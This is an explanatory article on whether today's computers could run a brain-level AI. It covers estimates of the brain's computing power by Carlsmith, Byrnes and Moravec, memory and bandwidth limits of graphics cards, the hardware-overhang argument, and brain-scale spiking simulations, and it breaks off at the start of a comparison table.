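# Does hardware set the pace of AI? Brain simulation on present computers and the problem of understanding how minds are built

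## The claim that computers are already fast enough

Hardware sufficiency is the hypothesis that existing computers could run a system as capable as a human brain if someone had the right software. On this view, artificial intelligence (AI) still needs an account of how a mind works, but not faster chips. John McCarthy, who gave the field its name in the 1950s, thought the computers of the late 1970s were fast enough, and bloggers and AI safety researchers have since argued the same about desktop and gaming machines.

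### Brains and computers

A human brain contains about 86 billion neurons, cells that signal to one another with brief electrical pulses called spikes. Spikes pass from one neuron to the next through junctions called synapses. The brain has between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses, or roughly 1,000 to 10,000 per neuron. A spike that arrives at a strong synapse makes the receiving neuron much more likely to fire a spike of its own, or much less likely if the synapse is inhibitory. A weak synapse has little effect. Learning changes the strengths of synapses, and most neuroscientists think that a person's memories and skills are stored largely in these strengths.

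Neurons are much slower than computer chips. In *A real-time simulation of the human brain* (2004), the computer engineer Steve Furber puts a neuron's typical rate at a few tens of spikes a second, whereas a chip runs through several billion cycles a second. But the brain has a great many synapses, and they can all work at once.

Three quantities matter on the computer's side. Speed is the number of floating-point operations (additions, multiplications and the like) the machine performs each second, or FLOP/s. Memory is how much data it can hold. Memory bandwidth is how fast the processor can read and write that data. People who compare brains with computers often forget bandwidth. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gaming PCs, performs about 8 × 10^13 FLOP/s but reads only about 10^12 bytes a second, so it can do about eighty operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. If a program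 stored one byte for each of 10^14 synapses, the card would need a hundred seconds to read them all once, and faster arithmetic would not shorten that time.

Engineers can make software in two ways. They can write out the steps, which requires knowing them, or they can train a neural network, a program made of simple units whose connections have adjustable strengths, much like synapses. These strengths are numbers that start out random, and an automatic procedure adjusts them slightly over many examples until the network's outputs improve. Training a network usually takes vastly more computing than running it once.

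A computer can also copy a brain at different depths. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) uses "simulation" for a model that gives the same outputs as the original, and "emulation" for one that does so by reproducing the original's internal causes at some stated level of detail. In the report's example, a language model trained on one person's diary can imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely invent an answer. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory, or report that there was none.

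### The argument in three steps

The case for hardware sufficiency usually comes as part of a longer argument:

1. Existing hardware matches the brain in everything that matters for intelligence.
2. What is missing is design knowledge, meaning an account of how the system works that is compact enough to let someone build another one that does the same job. This is hard to get because brains are opaque: a scientist could observe every part and still not know how the whole works. Trained networks have the same property, so building one does not automatically supply the explanation.
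3. Hardware therefore does not set the pace of AI. The date depends on when somebody has the necessary ideas.

Whether computers are already fast enough affects how suddenly human-level AI could spread, as the neuroscientist and futurist Anders Sandberg explained in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a summary of a talk he gave with Carl Shulman. If computing power is the obstacle, the first human-level system will use nearly all the hardware its builders can afford, and it can multiply only as fast as new chips appear. If software is the obstacle, chips will keep improving while researchers look for the right design. When one of them finds it, there will be spare hardware, and the builders can immediately run many copies, or very fast ones. Sandberg called this surplus a hardware overhang, and he thought such a sudden breakthrough dangerous because most societies would be unprepared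 for it.

The first step has a weak version, in which a large cluster of thousands of processors wired together is enough to match a brain, and a strong version, in which one commodity machine is enough. Evidence for the weak version does little to support the strong one, since a simulation that takes up a whole supercomputer doesn't show that a gaming PC would be enough. The two versions also differ in their practical consequences, because a government can find and inspect a data centre but has little hope of keeping track of every gaming PC.

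### Who has made the claim

McCarthy (2007), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, a set of questions and answers for laymen, wrote that the computers of thirty years earlier were "fast enough if only we knew how to program them". This was his opinion, and he gave no calculation to support it. He reasoned that computers had plenty of speed and memory, and that their abilities matched the intellectual mechanisms programmers understood well enough to write down. If a machine needed an enormous amount of calculation to equal a person, he took this to show only that its designers had missed a mechanism. For example, chess programs of the day played at grandmaster level by examining huge numbers of positions, and he expected better understanding to yield human-level play with far less computing.

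His other example, Go, turned out differently. Go programs were still very bad in 2007, a "scandalous weakness" that McCarthy blamed on a missing mechanism, the human habit of dividing the board into smaller positions and then working out how they interact. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players. It combined search with trained networks and a great deal of hardware, and its engineers had not explicitly programmed the mechanism McCarthy described. McCarthy accepted that a "child machine" that learned from experience would eventually work, but he seems not to have expected learning to replace so much of the programmer's understanding.

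John Lawrence Aspden's blog post *Intelligence Explosion* (2012) makes the strong version of this claim. Aspden estimated that matching the brain would take one transistor for each synapse, or 10^14 in all, while the largest commercial processors had about 10^9, a hundred thousand times too few. But a transistor on such a chip switches about three billion times a second and a neuron fires at most about a thousand times, so the chip was also about three million times faster. Aspden concluded that a cheap desktop computer could do what the brain does at ten times the speed, if anyone could work out what the brain does. Trading speed for size works less well than this suggests, because one transistor can stand in for a hundred thousand synapses in turn only if the machine fetches each synapse's state from memory when its turn comes. Memory bandwidth then becomes the limit, and switching speed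 hardly matters.

The pseudonymous writer lsusr made five predictions in *[Prediction] We are in an Algorithmic Overhang*, a post on LessWrong, a web forum where much of the discussion of AI risk takes place. They were that the brain uses a learning algorithm radically different from that of present networks, that a handful of scientific papers could set it out, that these would be about as long and as difficult as Einstein's of 1905, that the algorithm would be running at scale on silicon within ten years of publication, and that within another ten a start-up could afford to run it at a level beyond the cleverest human alive. (Readers pointed out that this situation is usually called a *hardware* overhang, and lsusr agreed.) One critic gave the prediction about the short algorithm a 75% chance, but the one about silicon within ten years far less than 5%, because a neuron has between a thousand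 and a hundred thousand connections and a transistor perhaps ten.

lsusr (2021), in *[Prediction] We are in an Algorithmic Overhang, Part 2*, later gave the reasoning, which works by elimination. lsusr considered four things AI might lack: data, hardware, the ability to write complicated software, and theory. lsusr ruled out data because the internet holds more of it than a human genome and a human lifetime together, and hardware because more of it would not bring existing algorithms to human level. The software is probably short, though lsusr based this only on "gut instinct", so theory is what remains. The hardware step is the weakest, because even if more hardware would not fix existing algorithms, it does not follow that present hardware is ample for a new one. On that point, lsusr gave a probability of more than 50% that the new algorithm would run well enough on off-the-shelf machines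 for a start-up to build a superintelligence.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain's learning algorithms, has developed the strong version in the most detail. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he gave a 75% chance that one gaming PC with an RTX 4090 could run a human-level AI at human speed, given a few years of work on efficiency after the discovery. By human level he meant able to do science like the mathematician John von Neumann. He argued that 10^14 FLOP/s was a generous upper estimate of the brain's computation, and that an adult brain stores no more than about ten gigabytes of useful information. After a reader reminded him that Kim Peek had reportedly memorised thousands of books almost word for word, Byrnes raised the storage figure to a hundred gigabytes but kept his 75% estimate. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he expected one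 consumer graphics card to be enough even to train such a system from scratch.

Byrnes quotes an even bolder claim by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, that a superintelligence could probably fit human-level intelligence onto a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. Yudkowsky adds that human engineers might fit it onto a home computer from 1995 after a hundred or a thousand years of trying. Byrnes doubts the claim about the 286 because the chip can address only 16 megabytes of memory, and processing live video alone would probably take more operations than it can perform.

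A commenter on the Alignment Forum's copy of *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI* objected to Byrnes's own figure, because the card reaches its rated speed only on dense matrix multiplication. This is regular arithmetic on large, full tables, in which the chip uses each number many times after fetching it. Brain activity is sparse, with few synapses carrying a spike at any moment, so a program that followed them one by one would leave most of the card's arithmetic units idle. The objection is strongest if the program has to copy the brain's way of working, but Byrnes assumes that it will not have to.

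The roboticist Hans Moravec took the opposite view. Replying to the economist Robin Hanson in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), he wrote that computer power was "the pacing factor for AI".

### Brain data and design knowledge

"We don't know how the brain works" can mean that nobody has the brain data needed to copy a particular brain (its wiring, the strengths of its connections and the properties of its cells), or that nobody has the principles, the design knowledge of the second step. Either could be found without the other. A laboratory with enough data might run a working copy of a brain that it did not understand, and an engineer who knew the principles would not need a map of anybody's brain. lsusr had written that if the brain's core algorithm proved too complicated for a handful of papers, nobody would build a superintelligence by 2121. Donald Hobson, a commenter on lsusr's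 second post, replied that people could then build something else, or possibly copy "lots of data with little understanding".

The hardware needed depends on whether programmers understand how a mind works or can only simulate the brain in detail. Byrnes gives the example of a laptop multiplying two numbers. It can do this directly in a few cycles, or it can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator doing the multiplication, which gives the same answer but takes many thousands of times as much computation. Similarly, the Super Nintendo of 1990 ran at about 3 megahertz, and rough imitations ran well on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s because the programmers knew which details players would never miss. A programmer who wanted a perfectly faithful copy struggled to run it in real time at 3 gigahertz.

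The strong version of the claim therefore assumes knowledge that, according to the second step, is missing. A gaming PC may be enough for someone who understands the brain's algorithm, but far too small for someone who has only a map of its cells. Byrnes allows a factor of about a hundred for the difference and admits that he doesn't justify the number. He lists several ways he might be badly wrong, the most likely being that researchers will miss some important principle and make up for it with brute force.

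Both kinds of knowledge are scarce. Byrnes notes in *Foom & Doom 1* that there are dozens of contradictory theories of the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain that he considers the main source of human intelligence. The simulations that support some of these theories are toy models. Zanichelli and colleagues describe brain models as severely short of measurements. Records of wiring and activity from the same animal are very rare, and wiring alone does not determine how the cells behave. They also identify memory and the links between processors, rather than raw speed, as the main hardware limits for simulating a mammal's brain.

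Furber asked which features of a neuron compute and which only keep it alive, supply it with energy or are left over from evolution. Until someone can answer, nobody knows which data to collect. Sandberg therefore warned that although brain emulation seems to avoid the need to understand how minds work, it might be held up by the neuroscience and lead to its own hardware overhang, in which computers are fast enough to run an emulation but nobody knows how to build one.

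### From fast enough to setting the pace

Even if the first two steps hold, so that a desktop machine could run a mind and only the design is missing, the third does not follow, because finding the design may take far more computing than running it. McCarthy pictured a person who thinks hard and then writes a program. The science-fiction writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge, in his 1993 essay *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, thought that devising the software would involve "lots of false starts". Each false start is a program that somebody has to run. If researchers had to try a thousand candidate designs, and each needed the equivalent of a twenty-year upbringing before they could judge it, the search would take twenty thousand machine-years. Only the owner of a very large cluster could then find the design, even though the finished mind would run on a desktop machine.

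There is also dispute over how much computing an upbringing takes. Byrnes observes that turning a newborn into a twenty-year-old engineer takes about twenty times as much brain activity as a year of the engineer's work. He cites an estimate by Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI policy, that the same ratio for present AI is several hundred million. Byrnes has no good explanation for the gap, and he relies on the human ratio when he expects one graphics card to be enough for training. That ratio covers a single lifetime and leaves out the evolution that produced a brain able to learn so much in twenty years. Byrnes answers that the design must be fairly simple, since it fits into a small genome. That may well be so, but a short genome puts no limit on how long evolution had to search for the design.

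Hobson distinguished what existing algorithms could do with more hardware from what better algorithms could do with existing hardware, two questions that lsusr had treated as one. He thought either approach would probably lead to superintelligence. If so, hardware could still set the pace, because someone might build an inefficient system on an enormous cluster before anyone discovered an efficient program that could run on a gaming PC. The supply of chips would then determine when superintelligence arrived.

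Sandberg pointed out in 2010 that computing capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without any comparable leap in machine intelligence. He suspected that inventions come one after another and that extra resources do little to speed them up, so ten thousand people working for one year probably cannot match a thousand working for ten. He was writing before engineers began to train networks on a very large scale, and even then he granted that faster machines had brought striking gains in chess, computer vision and text processing. Hanson had already warned against reading too much into such gains. Many AI researchers had long avoided fields like these because they thought processor speed limited progress there. They had instead chosen fields they thought were limited by how much their programs knew, where a faster processor might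 not help at all. Hanson wanted a "production function", an economist's formula that would give the rate of successful trials for any number of researchers and any speed of machine.

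## Estimating the computing power of a brain

Whether a gaming PC or a data centre could run a mind depends partly on how much computing a brain does. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) is probably the most thorough attempt to estimate this, and Byrnes started from it for his own estimate. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know when advanced AI might arrive. He consulted more than thirty experts, most of them neuroscientists.

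Carlsmith estimated how many FLOP/s would be enough for any cognitive task a human brain can do, such as reviewing a scientific paper within a week. He compares this to wondering whether you have enough bricks for a bridge when the only bridge you know of is made of steel. Studying it might convince you that 100,000 bricks are enough, but you wouldn't learn whether 20,000 would do. His estimates are likewise amounts that ought to be enough, and the true minimum could be much lower. They also assume that the computer has all the memory and bandwidth it can use and that somebody has written the software.

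### Counting spikes

Carlsmith puts most weight on what he calls the mechanistic method, which adds up the cost of modelling the brain's parts. To decide which parts matter, he reasons that a process inside a cell can affect behaviour only by changing the signals that the cell sends to other cells. A model that gets the signals right can leave out the rest. Most of the traffic consists of spikes arriving at synapses, so he counts those first:

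- 10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 spike per second = 10^13 to 10^15 arrivals per second
- 10^13 to 10^15 arrivals per second × 1 to 100 FLOP each = 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s

Neurons fire less often, on average, than many estimates assume. Several older estimates used 100 spikes a second, and Furber's typical neuron fires a few tens of times a second. Neurons can fire that fast, but the brain doesn't have enough energy for all of them to keep it up. In 2003 Peter Lennie calculated from the energy used by each spike that neurons in the cortex average about 0.16 spikes a second. An average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes, and an average of 13 would use more than the whole body. Direct recordings often give higher rates, but electrodes may tend to pick up the most active cells.

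At the low figure of one FLOP, the program handles each spike arriving at a synapse with a single addition, adding the synapse's strength to the receiving neuron's voltage. Carlsmith guesses that eight-bit numbers would be precise enough for this. The high figure of 100 allows for complications. For example, a synapse's effect on the next neuron rises and fades over some milliseconds, and the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar estimated that modelling this takes 40 FLOP per spike.

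The program must also work out when each neuron fires. A brain has thousands of times more synapses than neurons, but a synapse receives a spike once a second or less, whereas a simulation typically updates each neuron a thousand times a second. The simulation therefore has to handle roughly as many neuron updates as spikes arriving at synapses. Updating 10^11 neurons takes between 10^13 FLOP/s with a very crude rule and 10^17 FLOP/s with the Hodgkin–Huxley model, a classic set of equations for the currents that flow through a neuron's membrane. Carlsmith expects that many computational neuroscientists would consider this model more detailed than necessary.

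The computation needed for learning is harder to estimate, because researchers do not agree on how the brain learns. In artificial networks, the standard training procedure roughly doubles the arithmetic of a step, and several of the experts favoured a similar figure for the brain. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP per arriving spike for learning too. The brain also signals in other ways, including through chemicals that diffuse through the tissue and non-neuronal cells called glia. He thinks these matter but would add little to the total, because most are slow, imprecise or comparatively rare.

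Carlsmith's estimates for synapses, firing and learning fall in about the same range because of how he made them. He started from one FLOP per arriving spike, noticed that allowing a hundred times more would cover many of the complications, and rounded heavily. He admits that his low and high ends are neither principled nor fully independent.

The result also depends on when the program updates each synapse. A program that updates every synapse each millisecond, whether or not a spike has arrived, makes 10^17 to 10^18 updates a second, even if each update is simple. Some brain simulators work this way, while others update a synapse only when it receives a spike. Neurons spike so rarely that the second method reduces the number of updates by a factor of at least a thousand. Carlsmith's range assumes this method.

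### Scaling up from the eye

Another approach is to find a piece of the brain whose job a computer can already do, and then multiply. Moravec did this with the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. About a million nerve fibres carry its output to the rest of the brain. Moravec took the retina's job to be detecting edges and motion, and in his experience with robot vision each such detection took about 100 calculations. He allowed ten detections a second for each fibre, since people cannot tell apart separate images that come faster than that:

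10^6 fibres × 100 calculations × 10 per second = 10^9 calculations per second

The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the retina by Moravec's figures. He rounded this to 100,000 and arrived at 10^14 calculations per second for the whole brain.

Scaling by weight is disputable. Sandberg preferred to compare numbers of neurons, which gives a multiplier of only 1,000 to 10,000, while comparing synapses gives 100,000 to a million. Moravec replied that the retina's neurons are unusually small and tightly packed, so counting neurons would underestimate the computing power of the rest of the brain. Depending on the multiplier, his retina figure gives an estimate for the whole brain of between 10^12 and 10^15.

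The retina also does more than Moravec allowed for. It can anticipate where a moving object will be, signal when an expected flash fails to appear, and adapt to enormous changes in brightness. Researchers have since trained networks to predict the retina's output spikes, and these take far more computation than Moravec's program. Carlsmith estimates they would need 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for a whole retina, or 10^16 to 10^20 for a brain. He gives these figures little weight, partly because nobody has shown that the networks have to be so large. The networks also have a different task from Moravec's program, which had to find edges, not reproduce the retina's spikes.

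Carlsmith tried the same approach on the visual cortex, which processes input from the eyes. An efficient image classifier from 2019 uses about 10^9 FLOP per picture, or 10^10 FLOP/s at ten pictures a second, which is roughly how fast people can recognise images. To scale this up, he guessed what share of the visual cortex does something comparable, and how much larger the classifier would have to be to be as reliable as human vision. This gave a range of 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, though he doubts that the first question has a definite answer.

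### Energy and communication

Landauer's principle gives a rough upper limit on the computing power needed to replace a brain. It states that erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat, about 3 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most 7 × 10^21 bits a second. An ordinary FLOP erases at least one bit, because it turns two numbers into one and discards the originals. If replacing a brain never takes more than one FLOP for each bit the brain erases, 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s must be enough.

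The "if" matters because in theory a computer can do complicated calculations while erasing almost no information. But such reversible computing requires extremely delicate hardware, and the brain is warm, noisy and wasteful by this standard. One spike in the cortex releases tens of billions of times as much heat as the minimum for erasing a bit. Carlsmith therefore thinks the ceiling probably holds, though more because the brain clearly wastes energy than because of Landauer's principle.

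The last method compares how fast brains and computers move information. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who advised Open Philanthropy, estimated that the brain moves about 10^11 bytes a second between nearby neurons and 10^9 over long distances. Nvidia's V100, a data-centre chip from 2017, exceeds both rates, so its 10^14 FLOP/s might also match or exceed the brain's computation. The research group AI Impacts estimated 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. It treated each arriving spike as one step in a search through a network, then converted steps per second to FLOP/s using the ratio between the two in supercomputers. Carlsmith did not check either estimate and puts little weight on them. The V100 also compares much less favourably with the brain when memory is included.

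Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to match a human brain, and less than 10% likely that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed. These are personal judgements, and the experts he spoke to were not a representative sample. He suspects that those willing to discuss the question with him may have leaned towards low numbers.

### How much detail to copy

A much larger number comes out if the program has to reproduce the brain's chemistry as well as its spikes. In 2008 Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom published a roadmap for whole brain emulation that priced several levels of detail. Carlsmith gives these figures from it:

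| Level of detail | What the program follows | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Analog network population model | Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 |
| Spiking neural network | Spikes of individual neurons | 10^18 |
| Metabolome | Concentrations of chemicals inside cells | 10^25 |
| Protein complexes | States of the cells' molecular machinery | 10^27 |
| Single molecules | Random behaviour of each molecule | 10^43 |

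According to the roadmap, the consensus among people polled at a workshop on brain emulation was that the necessary level of detail lay somewhere between spiking networks and the metabolome. The computing estimates for those two levels differ by a factor of ten million. The lower, 10^18 FLOP/s, would take about ten thousand good gaming cards, which is well within reach of a large data centre, while the higher, 10^25 FLOP/s, would take a hundred billion. Zanichelli and colleagues still list which biological details a faithful emulation needs as a central, unresolved question.

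Carlsmith's range falls mostly below the roadmap's figure for spiking networks because he requires a program only to match what a brain can do, not how the brain does it. To show how misleading a count of parts can be, he applies his own mechanistic method to the V100, a chip with about 2 × 10^10 transistors that runs at about 10^9 cycles a second. Someone who didn't understand the chip might assume one FLOP per transistor per cycle and conclude that matching it takes 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, 200,000 times what it can actually do. An estimate based on counting synapses could likewise be too high, or it could be too low if something important happens at a finer level than the synapse.

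A neuron receives most of its inputs on dendrites, branches that spread out from the cell body. The simplest models ignore the branches and treat the cell as a point neuron, a single unit that adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold. The main evidence that a neuron does more computation than this comes from David Beniaguev and colleagues, who published a preprint in 2020 and a journal article in 2021. They took a multi-compartment model, which divides a neuron into many electrically distinct parts, and trained an artificial network to predict the model's output from its inputs, millisecond by millisecond. The network needed seven layers to do this accurately for one cell of the cortex.

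Carlsmith calculates that the network uses about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. For a brain of 10^11 neurons, that comes to 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, roughly two million times his own middle estimate. Most of the difficulty in imitating the neuron came from one kind of receptor, the NMDA receptor, which makes a synapse's effect depend on the activity of neighbouring synapses. When the researchers removed the receptor's currents from the neuron model, a small network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough to imitate it.

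A mind may need less computing power than the estimate of 2 × 10^21. Beniaguev and colleagues thought that a smaller network could probably do the same job. Their network also had to predict the cell's exact voltage and the timing of each spike, and the brain may not depend on either so precisely. More importantly, the computing power needed to predict a thing is different from the computing power needed to do its work. Carlsmith points out that it takes a supercomputer to predict a hurricane, even though a hurricane can't do the work of a supercomputer.

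A neuron that helps locusts avoid collisions shows how large the difference might be. It responds to approaching objects, and researchers think the complicated electrical behaviour of its dendrites and cell body amounts to taking logarithms, adding and multiplying. A program could do those calculations directly, without simulating the cell. But writing such a program requires knowing what the neuron is for, and nobody knows this for most of the brain.

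Carlsmith credits another argument, based on the shape of dendrites, to Dario Amodei, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy and now head of the AI company Anthropic. Suppose a point neuron adds up 1,000 inputs at one FLOP each and then applies a threshold that takes ten, for a total of 1,010 FLOP. If the neuron instead has ten branches, each of which adds up 100 inputs and applies its own threshold before passing the result to the cell body, the total rises only to 1,120. Because a dendrite is a tree, it cannot have more branches than inputs, so branching adds only a limited number of FLOP even if it lets the neuron do much more interesting things.

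Simulating dendritic branches adds little computation only if the program already processes every input at every step. Carlsmith's low estimates assume that a synapse needs no computation until a spike arrives. If the branches need updating every millisecond regardless, a hundred or a thousand of them per neuron could increase the computation a hundredfold or a thousandfold. He considers dendrites the largest source of uncertainty about how much computation it takes to work out when neurons fire.

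Beniaguev's group proposed training a living cortical neuron to do something that seems to require a deep network, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence that neurons compute far more than simple models of them do, though Christiano was very sceptical that a single cell could manage such a task.

### The case for lower numbers

Byrnes thinks Carlsmith was too cautious. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, he cuts the top of the range for spike arrivals from 10^15 to 10^14 a second. He thinks even his own limit of 10^14 FLOP/s is generous, partly because he doesn't expect a good program to have a simulated neuron for each real one. In his simplified example, a dendrite responds only when ten neighbouring synapses receive spikes at once. A chip could check for this with elementary logic, and a programmer who understood what the ten synapses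 were jointly signalling could replace them with a single number. The cortex groups its neurons into narrow columns of about a hundred, and Byrnes guesses that a future programmer might write each column as one unit.

Recordings give this some support. The activity of several thousand neighbouring neurons often varies in only about ten independent ways, so ten numbers would describe most of what they are doing. Brains may use so many cells for so few quantities because single neurons are unreliable, a problem that computers don't have. The brain also had to be made of living cells, fit inside a skull and run on 20 watts. Carlsmith agrees with Byrnes at least on the direction. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), a summary of his work, the reasons to think that less computing would be enough seemed stronger to him than the reasons to think that more is necessary.

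The commenter who objected to applying a graphics card's rated speed to sparse brain activity still accepted 10^14 spike arrivals a second as the better middle estimate. The objection arises because a brain stores the strength of a synapse in the synapse, where it is used, while an ordinary processor has to fetch that value from a separate memory.

Another critic, a computer engineer who works on chips for running AI models, thought that memory was the real obstacle. Allowing one byte for each of 68 trillion synapses, or 68 terabytes in total, he calculated that storing the synapses would take about twenty times as many data-centre cards as doing the arithmetic. But he also expected engineers to find a better design than the brain's, just as they built airliners without flapping wings. Byrnes asked why that better design would still need 68 terabytes, when existing networks could already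 write text, recognise images and control robots with a hundred to a hundred thousand times less memory.

Byrnes suspects that counting synapses overstates the brain's useful storage by a factor of a hundred to a thousand. A synapse takes part in calculations as well as storing information, so a fact used in a thousand different calculations might occupy a thousand synapses. This is plausible, but the extra capacity may help people learn quickly. Artificial networks often learn better when they are much larger than they need to be to store what they finally know. If the same is true of brains, a program without the extra capacity might know as much as a person but learn more slowly.

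### Memory on a graphics card

According to Zanichelli and colleagues, a single graphics processor can now simulate an entire insect-sized nervous system. At mammalian scale, memory and the links between processors limit simulations more than arithmetic does.

Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card that went on sale in 2025, illustrates the imbalance. It has 32 gigabytes of memory, reads about 1.8 terabytes a second and performs about 10^14 FLOP/s. Suppose a program stores one byte for each of 10^14 synapses, reads each byte once a second and does one FLOP with it. This is close to Carlsmith's lowest estimate that still includes every synapse.

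| Resource | What the program needs | What one card has | Cards needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 10^14 FLOP/s | About 10^14 FLOP/s | 1 |
| Memory bandwidth | 100 terabytes per second | 1.8 terabytes per second | 56 |
| Memory | 100 terabytes | 32 gigabytes | About 3,100 |

The 3,100 cards needed for memory would have more than enough memory bandwidth, since each card can read all 32 gigabytes of its own memory in about 18 milliseconds. But the cards would also have to exchange spikes, and an RTX 5090's connection to the rest of the computer carries about 64 gigabytes a second, less than a twenty-fifth of the rate at which the card reads its own memory. If the program had to update every synapse each millisecond, memory bandwidth would again be the tighter limit, requiring about 56,000 cards.

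One byte per synapse is also optimistic, because it covers only the strength of the connection. The program has to store which neuron each synapse leads to, and a number that can identify any one of 86 billion neurons takes 37 bits. This brings the total to about six bytes per synapse, which requires nearly 19,000 cards. If the brain has 10^15 synapses, the simulation needs ten times as many cards.

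Programmers can sometimes avoid storing the wiring. Carlsmith mentions that the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich did not have the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the synapses of a simulated brain, so his program regenerated the anatomy at every time step. This works when the wiring follows a rule the programmer made up. It wouldn't work for a copy of a particular person's brain, because no short rule will regenerate what that person has learned.

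Slower storage is much cheaper. Five large hard drives can hold 100 terabytes, and an enthusiast could connect them to a gaming PC. But reading them once would take nearly a day, so simulating each second of brain activity would take about a day.

By these figures, one gaming PC cannot run a brain synapse by synapse at anything like normal speed, even if the lowest estimates of the arithmetic are right. The strong version of hardware sufficiency therefore requires a program that fits what matters about 10^14 synapses into about a three-thousandth of the space. Byrnes believes this is possible, but his revised figure of a hundred gigabytes for an adult's useful knowledge is three times what an RTX 5090 can hold. The rest would have to sit in the PC's main memory, which is considerably slower. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, takes up 350 gigabytes in its usual form,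 enough to fill eleven of these cards, and falls well short of a human mind. His 75% therefore rests mainly on a belief that somebody will find a very compact design, and we can't determine from physiological calculations whether one exists.

The weak version is much more plausible. An AI data centre with a few thousand cards, or even twenty thousand, is ordinary. If simulating spikes and synaptic strengths is enough, existing clusters probably have the processing power and memory to run a human brain, though perhaps not at full speed. No existing cluster comes close if the simulation must also include the chemistry inside each cell.

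Neither conclusion bears on whether people can find the software. Carlsmith thinks that computers with enough FLOP/s probably exist already. If so, he says, superintelligent aliens limited to human computers could write a program that does everything a brain does. But he cautions that this gives very little indication of when human programmers could write one, or of how much computing they would use in the attempt.

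## Brain-scale simulations that have been run

Several research groups have run networks with as many simulated neurons as a human brain has real ones. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich did so in 2005 on 27 ordinary PC processors, which took fifty days to simulate one second. He couldn't store the model's anatomy, so he regenerated it instead. Such runs test the weak version of hardware sufficiency more severely than an estimate can, because a working program has to store its data and move them to where the arithmetic happens. Nearly all of the runs use point neurons, and none uses wiring that anyone has traced synapse by synapse through a whole mammalian brain.

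### One step of a simulation

A program that simulates spiking neurons advances time in short steps, often 0.1 or 1 millisecond long. At each step it updates the neurons, checks which have fired and delivers their spikes. If the network is spread over several machines, the machines must also exchange spikes.

The usual point neuron is the "leaky integrate-and-fire" model, whose voltage V follows the equation

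τ × dV/dt = −(V − E) + R × I

Here E is the resting voltage, I is the current coming in through synapses, R is the cell membrane's resistance, and τ determines how quickly the voltage leaks back towards rest. If τ is 10 milliseconds and each step lasts 0.1 milliseconds, the voltage of a neuron with no input keeps 99% of its distance from rest after each step. The program therefore multiplies that distance by 0.99 at each step and adds the effect of any current. If the voltage reaches the threshold, the program records a spike and resets the voltage.

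To deliver a neuron's spike, the program looks up that neuron's outgoing connections. *Runtime Construction of Large-Scale Spiking Neuronal Network Models on GPU Devices* (Golosio, Villamar and colleagues, 2023) describes software that stores six numbers for each connection, including the sending neuron, the receiving neuron, the strength and the delay. Spikes take time to travel, so the program holds each one in a buffer and counts the time steps. When the count matches a connection's delay, the program adds its strength to the receiving neuron's input.

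*Fast simulations of highly-connected spiking cortical models using GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulation of one square millimetre of cortex on a gaming card from 2018, using the card's graphics processor (GPU). The simulation had about 77,000 neurons and 300 million connections, or synapses, and ran at close to real time. A human brain with 10^14 synapses has about 330,000 times as many.

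A patch of cortex this size can produce about a billion synaptic events a second, according to *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025). In each step of 0.1 milliseconds, the program therefore updates 77,000 neurons and delivers about 100,000 synaptic events. The deliveries usually take longer than the updates. The neurons' voltages are stored side by side in memory, so the processor can read them in order, but a spike's targets are scattered, and the processor may have to wait for memory at each one before doing a single addition.

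Exchanging spikes between machines causes further delays. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) measured this in a simulation of 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on the Chinese supercomputer LineShine. The average message was 357 bytes, but network links reach full speed only with messages of several thousand bytes. Sent on its own, the average message would use about 4% of a link's capacity, so the team bundled messages together. Simulated spikes, like those in the brain, also take time to reach their targets. The delay averaged 76 steps, which let the program send many spikes early while the processors were busy with other work. These changes made the simulation 59% to 262% faster than the standard method, depending on the size of the run.

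Even so, the run used only about 1% of the machine's peak arithmetic speed. The 18,432 nodes (the linked computers that make up a supercomputer) can together reach about 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s, and the simulation sustained 2.4 × 10^16. The commenter who told Byrnes that sparse brain activity would leave a chip's arithmetic units idle was right about programs of this kind.

Connections also take up most of the memory, and Feldman (2018) explained in *Software Breakthrough Paves the Way for Full Brain Simulations on Exascale Supercomputers* how better software helps here too. An older version of NEST, a widely used simulation program, kept data about every neuron in the network on every node. After its developers stopped doing this and reorganised the data, simulating one second of activity in a network of 520 million neurons took 5.2 minutes instead of 28.5 on the same supercomputer.

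### The runs compared

The table lists the main simulations of mammalian brains. The slowdown factor is the number of seconds of computing needed to simulate one second of brain activity, and a dash marks a missing figure.

| Run | Neurons | Synapses | Hardware | Slowdown factor | Source of the wiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
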